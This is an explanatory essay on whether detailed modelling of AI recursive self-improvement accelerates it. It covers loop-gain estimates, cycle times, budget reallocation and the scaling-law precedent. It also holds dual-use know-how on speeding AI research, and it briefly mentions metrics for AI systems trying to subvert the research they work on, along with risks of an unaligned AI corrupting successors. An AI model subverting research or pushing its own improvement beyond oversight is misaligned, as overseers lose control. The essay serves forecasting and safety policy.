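# Does modelling recursive self-improvement in detail speed it up, and when is the understanding worth the cost?

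## What it means to model recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to developing the next ones. This could speed up AI progress, perhaps a great deal. Researchers model RSI to forecast how fast AI will improve and to prepare for it. Their models are simplified mathematical descriptions of how human researchers, AI tools and computing power combine to produce the next generation of AI.

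Suppose a team inside an AI company, or an outside group with access to the company's records, wants to model exactly how AI speeds up that company's research. To get early warning of a sudden acceleration, the team plans to record how much time AI saves on writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and where work waits for a person or for free computer chips. A colleague objects that the finished model would also show the company what is holding its research back, which could help it go faster. If the colleague is right, an effort to prepare for fast AI progress would make that progress happen sooner.

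Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, helped write a 2026 paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement (RSI). In a METR note about the paper, they call its estimates a loose first draft and hope to arrive at "a more operationally useful model of RSI" for forecasting. A model that is operationally useful to a forecaster could well be useful to a research director too.

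### The feedback loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularising the term RSI from 2001 and plausibly with coining it. Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff was already modelling self-improvement with differential equations in 1985.

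The loop started with systems much weaker than Good's machine, which had to surpass people first. One of Ord's early examples is a 2022 project in which AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Since then AI has taken over a large part of the everyday work of AI development. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its staff still make most of the decisions about which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach.

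In rough outline, one turn of the loop now starts with a company training a model. Its researchers use the model to write code and run experiments, and some of the experiments lead to a better training method. With that method, the same amount of computing power ("compute") yields a more capable model, which the company uses for the next round of experiments.

Modellers need some terms to describe how strong the loop is. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it rises as methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *Research effort* is the combined input to finding better algorithms: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems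 that act as researchers.

An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. For example, if one per cent more compute for experiments led to half a per cent more algorithmic improvement, the elasticity would be 0.5. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

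Cunningham and colleagues do not assume, as Good did, that machines able to design machines would set off an explosion. New ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a shortage of one input may hold back the others. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can still accelerate over calendar time when each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the research community's capacity for work and its stock of reusable results grow fast enough to compensate. The strength of the feedback loop is therefore an empirical question, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that it is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

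### Rival definitions

People who disagree about RSI are often talking about different things. The METR note sorts the common usages by how strict they are. Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and many others use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. *From Grind to Grasp* instead requires that a system help produce a successor that is better at making further improvements, and that such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

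RSI has been under way for years by the loosest of these definitions but has not begun by Anthropic's, as the company says. Ord deliberately uses the term for the entire range, from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and from gains that die out to gains that grow explosively. This broad definition suits the question of whether modelling speeds up RSI, because a company can speed up a loop in which people still do most of the work. Using it requires stating how much of the work AI is doing in each case.

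Automation and acceleration can also occur separately. Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers and at equal cost. A company could reach that point and still make slower progress because good ideas had become scarce. Progress could also accelerate at a company where people still set every research direction.

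### Building, measuring and modelling

The objection in the opening example is about modelling the loop. Modelling is easy to confuse with building systems that improve themselves, or with measuring how much AI already speeds up research.

Researchers are now openly trying to build RSI. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a laboratory dedicated to it. Academic and corporate researchers also organised what the magazine Foom described as the first formal workshop explicitly focused on RSI, for the April 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences. In their proposal, they expected more than 500 people and said little about safety. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal and the AI institute Mila, told Foom that this was "unconscionable", and that the field was treating RSI like "some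 random, arcane math problem". Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, conceded that the organisers could make the emphasis on safety clearer. But Zhuge thought RSI was at an early stage, wanted to encourage a broad range of methods, and said that research on its safety would be very welcome.

Krueger's complaint about people trying to make RSI happen does not apply to people trying to understand it. Ord, for example, models RSI but thinks it might be extremely dangerous. It could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and society's ability to respond, and it could let a single unaligned AI corrupt every later system. Larger jumps between models would also leave less chance to learn from the harms of intermediate ones. Ord says that these could be strong reasons against pursuing RSI and raises the possibility of monthly speed limits and enforced pauses. The rest of the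 paper is about the mathematics of the loop, which is relevant because anyone setting a speed limit needs some idea of what determines the speed.

Measuring means tracking what AI has already changed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, including how researchers divide their time, how a company divides its compute, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research they are working on. Anthropic has published several such figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios that the aim of publishing was to "give people a sense of what's coming" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

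Measurement can serve safety directly. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) urges companies to start measuring warning signs immediately and to pause development if they appear before protective measures are in place. Anthropic and OpenAI both report metrics on the automation of their research, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a level at which those metrics would trigger limits.

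Modelling recursive self-improvement means working out what would happen if something changed, such as compute for experiments doubling or AI learning to do the one task that still needs a person. Measurements alone often cannot settle this. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly all of its research but still depends on people for high-level direction. Its automation metrics would be high while progress stayed near its old pace. Automating that last activity could then accelerate progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Predicting this requires an account of how the tasks fit together. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that new data may not bring experts who disagree about the future of AI research closer together, because they start from different assumptions about how that research works. CSET still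 thinks that better indicators would be valuable.

Each of the three activities can inform the others. For example, a record of where researchers lose time is a measurement that a modeller can use as an input and a manager can act on right away.

### What makes a model detailed

Models of RSI differ in how finely they divide the research process. Toy models are the coarsest. They have a few aggregate quantities and rely on public data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the pace of software progress with the growth of the research effort behind it. The AI Futures Model, which is used for forecasting, has 33 parameters, while METR's (2026) simplified version has eight. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how detailed a model is, because a model can have dozens and still treat a whole company as one box that turns researchers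 and chips into better algorithms. A detailed model separates the steps, inputs and bottlenecks of one developer's research.

The source of the data also matters. Outsiders often have to use stand-ins, as the Forethought paper does when it uses the number of human researchers in the field to represent research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled company-level data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models, and proposes experiments such as giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets. AI companies are well placed to run these experiments. They also have records that outsiders lack, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish some of these, including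 how they split research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI.

Models of the loop also differ in who has access to them. Anyone can run Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an early public model that Open Philanthropy released with a guide for non-technical readers. A model that draws on a company's internal records might be available only to the company's research managers, its safety staff, an outside auditor or a government.

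These choices are largely independent. An outsider can build an elaborate model from public data, and a company can fit a crude one to its private records. The colleague in the opening example has most reason to worry about a model that is fine-grained, fitted to internal data and available to the people who direct the research.

### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the colleague's objection runs as follows.

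1. The model correctly identifies what limits the developer's progress.
2. The developer did not already know this.
3. The developer can act on it.
4. Acting on it makes the feedback loop run faster.

Therefore, building the model brings more capable AI sooner than it would otherwise have come.

All four premises have to hold, and each can fail. For example, a model may be wrong about the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to the same data and got different results on how easily researchers' work and compute can replace each other, which is close to the question of whether compute is the bottleneck.

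Premise 2 looks weaker than it may at first. Anthropic has already written that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude produces it, and that people keep an advantage, for now, in research taste, the judgment of which questions and results are worth pursuing. Neither observation required a detailed model. To be useful, a detailed model would have to reveal something the staff cannot see in their daily work, such as which known bottleneck slows progress the most or which one will appear next.

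How much the developer can do depends on the bottleneck. A company can buy more reviewing tools or reassign its chips within weeks. It can do much less about the pace of chip manufacturing or the growth of the electricity grid, both of which Anthropic lists as possible constraints. Removing a bottleneck may also achieve little if another soon limits progress. But in the example from Chan and colleagues, a single human task holds back an otherwise automated process, so one correct diagnosis could make a large difference. Even if premise 4 is true, then, its implications could range from trivial to alarming, depending on the bottleneck.

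Even if all four hold, the team might reasonably continue the project, because a better-timed pause or an earlier warning could be worth a small acceleration.

The argument seems to have no canonical statement, and some of the works that might be expected to make it discuss other worries. Chan and colleagues, for example, rate how sensitive each of their metrics is. They note that detailed breakdowns of researchers' time could reveal a company's priorities or weaknesses, and suggest sharing some metrics only with auditors or government officials. Their concerns are competition, privacy, security and bad publicity. They do not list as a limitation that measuring might speed up the company doing it.

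An older precedent is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in which Yudkowsky set out a programme for modelling recursive self-improvement. He also announced a private mailing list where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would publish its results first, with the stated purpose of fostering high-quality research. Yudkowsky insisted that information about an intelligence explosion has value only if it might change what somebody does. The same test applies to harm, since a model can't speed up self-improvement unless it changes a developer's research decisions. If it changes nobody's safety decisions, it isn't worth even a small risk.

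## What public toy models say, and what a developer could learn from them

Public models of RSI grew out of the economics of growth. Cunningham and colleagues trace the literature to a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. Davidson's model centred on computing power and covered the whole economy. In it, about three years pass between AI that can do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

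More recent models focus on AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop is, and Ord studies how long each cycle takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) works out when small improvements grow as they pass through the loop and when they fade. All of these models use a few broad quantities, so how much they affect the speed of research depends on what a research manager could do with those quantities.

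### The loop, link by link

Cunningham and colleagues build their model in stages, starting with algorithmic efficiency, A. At first, people do all the research, and how fast A rises depends on the number of researchers and on A's current level. Past discoveries can speed up new ones by providing better tools, or slow them down by using up the easy ideas. The model captures this balance in a single elasticity, the percentage change in the flow of new improvements when A is one per cent higher. If the elasticity is exactly one, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at a steady percentage rate. If it is below one, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising. It is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and also below one in historical studies of software and AI algorithms.

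AI adds another path, through the feedback loop. A raises the models' capabilities, C, and more capable models increase research effort, R, which improves A further.

The strengths of the links along this path multiply because each link's output is the next link's input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one per cent more A gave two per cent more C, and one per cent more C gave 0.3 per cent more R. One per cent more A would then give 0.6 per cent more R. If any link's strength fell to zero, the loop would stop working, however strong the other links were.

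A affects new research through both paths at once, so their strengths add. If the direct effect were 0.5 and the path through AI had a strength of 0.4 (again, invented numbers), one per cent more A would raise the flow of new improvements by 0.9 per cent. Steady growth requires one per cent, so progress would gradually slow unless the company added people or chips. If the total strength were above one, progress would speed up even without them.

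Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into a form that they can compare with data. They subtract the direct effect from both sides and divide by what is left on the right, which gives:

(return to research) × (elasticity of R to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which A eventually rises when research effort is one per cent higher, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The product on the left is the loop gain.

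A company's revenue creates further loops. Better models bring in more money, which the company can spend on chips and data to make still better models. These loops add to the total, so a company could pass the threshold even if its research loop alone falls short. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their estimate, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

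### From 15% and 9% to a loop gain of 0.59

If progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that A triples each year. The number of researchers and the compute for experiments have also been roughly tripling each year, so the return is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. Doubling a model's training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 6.5 on the scale the paper uses for C. They assume that a method that halves the compute a model needs is worth as much as doubling the compute, so the same elasticity would apply to algorithmic efficiency.

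AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all, but by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. A gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points compounds to fourfold.

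Multiplying the paper's rounded figures (1 × 0.09 × 6.5) gives a loop gain of about 0.59. This calculation is illustrative, since the paper only compares 9% with 15%. At that gain, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further 0.59%, which leads to another 0.35%, and so on. If the elasticities stayed constant, the total, including the original 1%, would be about 2.4%. A loop gain below one can therefore still more than double the effect of each discovery, although the extra progress dies out unless people keep adding improvements of their own.

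### How much the estimate can bear

Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough and say they have "almost no evidence" on how research effort responds to capabilities. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker than 0.59. They also think the response is growing as models improve, which would make it stronger now than the average over those 16 points.

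METR (2026) tries to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers have become from the eightfold rise in code output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula implies that eight times as much code yields 2.8 times as much research. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on deep access to the company, estimates that recent capabilities progress is about twice the earlier rate and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

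Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this doubling implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Capabilities also depend on training compute, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates today's boost to labour at ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

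The twelvefold figure applies only to labour, whereas Cunningham and colleagues entered the fourfold gain in the calibration as if it applied to all research effort. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, twelve times the labour amounts to only about 3.5 times the research effort. The newer evidence makes a strong loop more plausible but doesn't show that the loop gain has passed one.

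The illustrative calculations in this table change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| Rounded figures from Cunningham and colleagues | 0.59 |
| AI multiplied research effort by 2.8, as in METR's coding example | 0.42 |
| AI multiplied labour by 4, and compute for experiments matters as much as labour | 0.28 |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

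Cunningham and colleagues cite the tenfold estimate alongside the threefold one. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while the tenfold estimate covers every stage. So the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining could depend on which stages a modeller counts. A developer could use its own records to narrow the range.

### What a research manager could use

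A manager can do little with two of the three terms. The return to research is an average over everything the company tried, so it doesn't show which projects to fund. The elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency is mostly determined by the technology.

A company would most like to raise the elasticity of research effort to capabilities, but the formula doesn't show how. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating this elasticity as the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. As an illustration, reaching the 15% threshold by this estimate would mean spending at least half the research budget on running AI. However, the share is a good stand-in for the elasticity only if the company already divides its budget well. Buying more AI agents than the research can use would raise the share without making AI any more helpful.

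Some evidence suggests that a company could overspend in this way. In a METR experiment that the paper describes, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer.

The paper also finds that the loop only needs models to be good at improving algorithms. A company that wanted the strongest possible loop could therefore concentrate on training models to do AI research, even if that meant neglecting skills that customers want. This is useful advice for a company that hasn't thought of it, but developers that already publish tests of their models' research skills presumably have.

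The threshold could also affect investment. In the simple series above, for example, raising the loop gain from 0.3 to 0.4 increases a discovery's total effect from 1.4 to 1.7 times its direct effect, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the total from 2.5 to 3.3 times. The closer a company believes its loop gain is to one, the more it expects to benefit from strengthening the loop, and the stronger its reason to move chips from serving customers to research. The company could estimate its loop gain by giving a new model to some teams and leaving others with the old one, and a safety team looking for early warning would want the same experiment.

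None of this shows which part of the company's research needs fixing. The paper comes closest when it separates algorithms that AI helps improve from those it doesn't, because progress then stalls on the second group.

### The time around the loop

The elasticity model treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to train and test a system before the system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether the most extreme kind of growth is possible.

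In that kind of growth, which Ord calls singular, capability would rise past every finite level by some fixed date. Ord proves that this requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The gains must also not fade so fast that capability stays below some ceiling. In an example from Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double in two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series ends after four years. If every cycle took at least six months, no gain per cycle, however large, could produce singular growth.

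Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but designing a better pretraining process takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Progress would probably speed up while AI shortened these cycles, then settle at a faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. That could still be dangerous, because a tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

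A company that passed the 15% threshold could conclude only that its progress was accelerating at that moment. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because later changes in the loop can outweigh what was measured.

A developer can measure its generation time in days and assign a team to reduce it. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report this time, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. If a regulator began tracking it, executives probably would too.

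But Ord's result gives a company little new reason to shorten its cycles. Over any ordinary planning period, the doubling time is what matters, and it depends on both cycle length and the gain per cycle. In Ord's example, a loop that doubles its input every second does as well as one that quadruples it every two seconds. Cycle length becomes decisive only over an unlimited number of cycles, which no company plans for.

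### The reproduction number

Burtsev's model includes both the strength of the loop and its delay. It centres on a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that survives) ÷ (rate at which research gets harder)

The potential gain is how much a more capable AI could raise later research productivity. Burtsev uses "operational closure" for the share of that gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment into the next system. A small improvement grows from cycle to cycle if the potential gain multiplied by this share is above one, and fades if it is below one.

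In the basic version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, and a loop whose reproduction number has just passed one may look like ordinary progress. Burtsev also finds that extra research effort can speed up the amplification only to a limit set by the cycle time. As an illustration, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a very high rate of research, a small lead would at best double about every ten months with a six-month cycle and about every five months with a three-month cycle. Cycle time matters more here than in the ordinary planning case because the company has run out of other ways to go faster.

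Burtsev's scenarios show how much a feedback loop can speed up AI progress while its reproduction number stays below one. Without feedback, the simulated AI reaches a human-level threshold after 24 years and a superintelligence threshold after 96. Weak feedback brings the human-level threshold forward by less than 3 years and the superintelligence threshold by about 22. Nobody has directly measured how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder, so Burtsev chose illustrative values for both, and the size of the speedup is not a forecast.

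Operational closure is the most practical idea in these toy models. A manager could use it to look for useful AI-generated work that never reaches the next AI system, perhaps because it is waiting for review or failed a safety check. But the toy model uses a single number for the whole process, so it can't show whether the most work is lost in review, testing or training. A manager who acted on the idea might also weaken checks that exist for good reasons.

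Burtsev also considers several developers together. The group could be self-amplifying even if each developer's reproduction number is below one, provided improvements spread strongly enough between them. In one scenario, three developers that share a great deal take 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for developers that share little, even though the sharing group puts in 20% less effort. If this is right, a public model that gave every developer a useful hint could matter more than its value to any one of them would suggest.

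### Attention and money

The argument for treating toy models as harmless is that their only inputs are researchers, chips and AI, which every AI executive already knows about. This seems largely right about technical guidance. Operational closure and the advice to train for research skills are partial exceptions, though neither would surprise an experienced research manager.

A toy model could still speed up RSI by attracting investment. It replaces a vague hope with a number and a threshold, and a company can then tell investors that it is approaching the threshold. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom and notes that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November 2026. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self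 Improvement*, warns that some of Anthropic's charts of its own acceleration come from its investor presentations, and that the company had an interest in showing acceleration.

These charts show measurements, though, and the promise of an explosion dates back to Good, so neither depends on an elasticity model. Much of the attention also came before the newest toy models. In July 2026, two months before the date on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptic's essay, describes belief in a fast takeoff as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Another toy model is unlikely to add much to the attention the idea already gets.

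The attention argument applies better to 2023, when fewer people were working on the subject and a new model could stand out. Davidson took the work directly to a developer as well, giving a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 about AI speeding up AI progress. Davidson asked companies to track the pace of software progress, test whether AI could do difficult AI research on its own, and measure how much it helped their staff. Davidson also asked them to have protections such as outside oversight and information security in place by the time the warning signs appeared.

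Anthropic now has a rule of this kind. According to Cotra, its July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI research automation is a plausible cause. Davidson's talk and the later proposal for Forethought may have influenced the policy. Anthropic could also have arrived at the same rule by watching its own engineers, and neither the talk nor Cotra's account shows which happened.

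There is even less evidence that public models have influenced the research itself. Davidson's talk, the 2026 models and the commentary on them don't describe any developer moving staff, chips or money because of a public model. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, since a company that took a useful idea from a public model would have little reason to announce it.

Anthropic has, however, shown which information it considers useful to competitors. It let METR publish broad conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

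## How a detailed model becomes a list of things to improve

A research manager has to decide what the next engineer should work on and which team gets the next thousand chips. Toy models give little help with this, but a team with a detailed model can use the calculation behind its forecast to rank the parts of the research by how much improving each would speed up progress.

### From measurement to reallocation

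The team begins by measuring each step of the research. *Pseudocode for the model*, a working document for a public model of AI takeoff, divides the research into designing an experiment, designing and writing the software, running it, and analysing the results. Better monitoring shortens the run. The model simulates ten research teams choosing among 10,000 imaginary experiments. It draws the durations from probability distributions and uses hand-set values for how much AI speeds up each step, so it is detailed but contains no company's data. A developer could replace the invented durations with its own records.

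Cunningham and colleagues also want staff numbers broken down by seniority and by role (researcher or engineer), and experiment compute broken down by research area. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. How a company divides its experiment compute among research areas could therefore matter a great deal.

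Next, the team chooses equations for how the steps combine, and adjusts the parameters until the model reproduces the company's past progress. Past records are least useful for estimating how well one input can replace another, because a growing company tends to add researchers and compute at the same time. Giving teams random budgets would help but would be expensive. As a cheaper method, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

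Once the team has fitted the model, it can calculate the elasticity of overall progress to each input, but it also needs to account for the inputs' costs to rank them. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a budget is divided well, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending, so an input whose elasticity is higher than its share should get more money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that code review takes 5% of the research budget and has an elasticity of 0.15, while running AI takes 30% and has an elasticity of 0.2. Moving 1% of the total budget from running AI to code review would raise spending on review by 20% and lower spending on AI by about 3%. Research effort would rise by about 2% on the same budget.

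Managers then move the staff and compute, and the team measures again, because relieving one bottleneck exposes another. The new measurements also test the model. If research effort rises by much less than 2%, one of the parameters was probably wrong.

If every elasticity already matched its share of spending, the company would gain nothing by moving money around. So the harm that the colleague in the opening example fears depends partly on how badly the company divides its budget now. Even a company that divides its budget well could learn which step would benefit most from a better tool.

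Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, explicitly connects measurement with acceleration. Jones models how a laboratory should divide a fixed budget between people and machines, and proposes measurements that would link AI benchmarks to "field-specific opportunities for accelerating progress". The fields include software and cancer treatment, and few people would object to faster progress on the latter.

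### When the costs of two processes add

Cunningham and colleagues give a simple rule for a system that depends on two processes, each of which uses compute. If the costs add, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the processes, A1 and A2, as follows:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose a company trains a model by having it attempt problems and then updating it on the results. AI agents have made the attempts nine times as efficient (A2 = 9) but have not improved the updates (A1 = 1). Each round of training uses 1 unit of compute for updates and a ninth of a unit for attempts, so overall efficiency is 0.9. The table shows what happens when one of the two efficiencies changes.

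| Change | Overall efficiency | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Attempts become twice as efficient | 0.95 | +5% |
| Attempts become free | 1.00 | +11% |
| Updates become twice as efficient | 1.64 | +82% |
| Attempts become half as efficient | 0.82 | −9% |
| Updates become half as efficient | 0.47 | −47% |

A modeller who saw only overall efficiency could still tell that progress was running out, because the gain from each doubling of A2 would have shrunk from 33% to 20% to 11% as agents raised it from 1 to 2, then 4, then 8. Extending that trend correctly predicts a stall but doesn't explain it. By separating the two processes, a modeller can see that the company should assign its engineers to updates.

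The calculation leaves out how hard each improvement is. Doubling the efficiency of updates is the better choice unless it costs more than about fifteen times as much as doubling the efficiency of attempts. It may also be impossible, because some algorithms, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, are close to a natural ceiling. For example, low-level code that already runs at 50% efficiency can only get twice as good. If the company does double the efficiency of updates, their share of the cost falls from 90% to 82%, and the company needs to recalculate the ranking.

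A regulator could use the same table to slow the company down. A rule that halved the efficiency of attempts, perhaps by requiring extra checks, would slow the company by 9%, while one that halved the efficiency of updates would slow it by 47%. Without the breakdown, a regulator might well choose the rule on attempts, which has much less effect.

Jones models a whole range of tasks instead of two processes. AI does some of them, people do the rest, and one parameter sets how much a slow task holds back the others. In this model, the elasticity of progress with respect to AI's productivity equals the share of research spending that goes to machines. That share falls as AI gets better at the tasks it already does.

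Suppose bottlenecks are as strong as in the two-process rule, and AI does half of all tasks at a hundredth of the human cost. Doubling AI's productivity at those tasks would speed up progress by between 5% and 6%. Extending AI to another tenth of all tasks would speed it up by about 43%. A company that knew this would spend less on improving what its AI already does well and more on training it to do tasks that people still do.

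### Scaling laws as a precedent

The best precedent is the scaling law, an equation that uses the results of many smaller training runs to predict how well a large language model will perform. Researchers usually measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They found that loss fell smoothly as the models, datasets and compute grew. From equations fitted to these results, they calculated that developers should use most of any increase in compute for a larger model and little of it for more training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) summarises their recommendation as making the model about 5.5 times as large and using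 only 1.8 times as much data when compute increases tenfold.

Developers mostly scaled up models rather than data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportions. They calculated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would be a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on about four times as much data. They built such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took much less compute to run than Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests, mainly because DeepMind had divided a similar amount of training compute differently between model size and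 data.

The history closely matches the six steps. Both teams measured small runs, fitted equations, calculated how loss changed with model size and data, and worked out which should get more of the compute budget. DeepMind then reallocated compute accordingly and measured the result.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that switching from the 2020 proportions to the 2022 ones made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a 3.7-fold gain equals about 15 to 17 months of progress.

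That figure probably overstates what the newer scaling law added. Gundlach and colleagues warn that it is unclear which recipe many developers were following, so their figure is not causal evidence. Some of the gain may also have come from undoing the earlier scaling law's advice, so a developer who had never read that advice might have had less to correct.

Later work showed that small details can change the advice. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 law and traced its different answer to the computation used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that need adjusting for each model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to the small size of the early models and to leaving out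 the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

The 2022 paper also contained mistakes. One of its three methods implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting software had stopped too early. Their own fit gives a ratio of about 20. They also calculated that error margins as narrow as the 2022 paper's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

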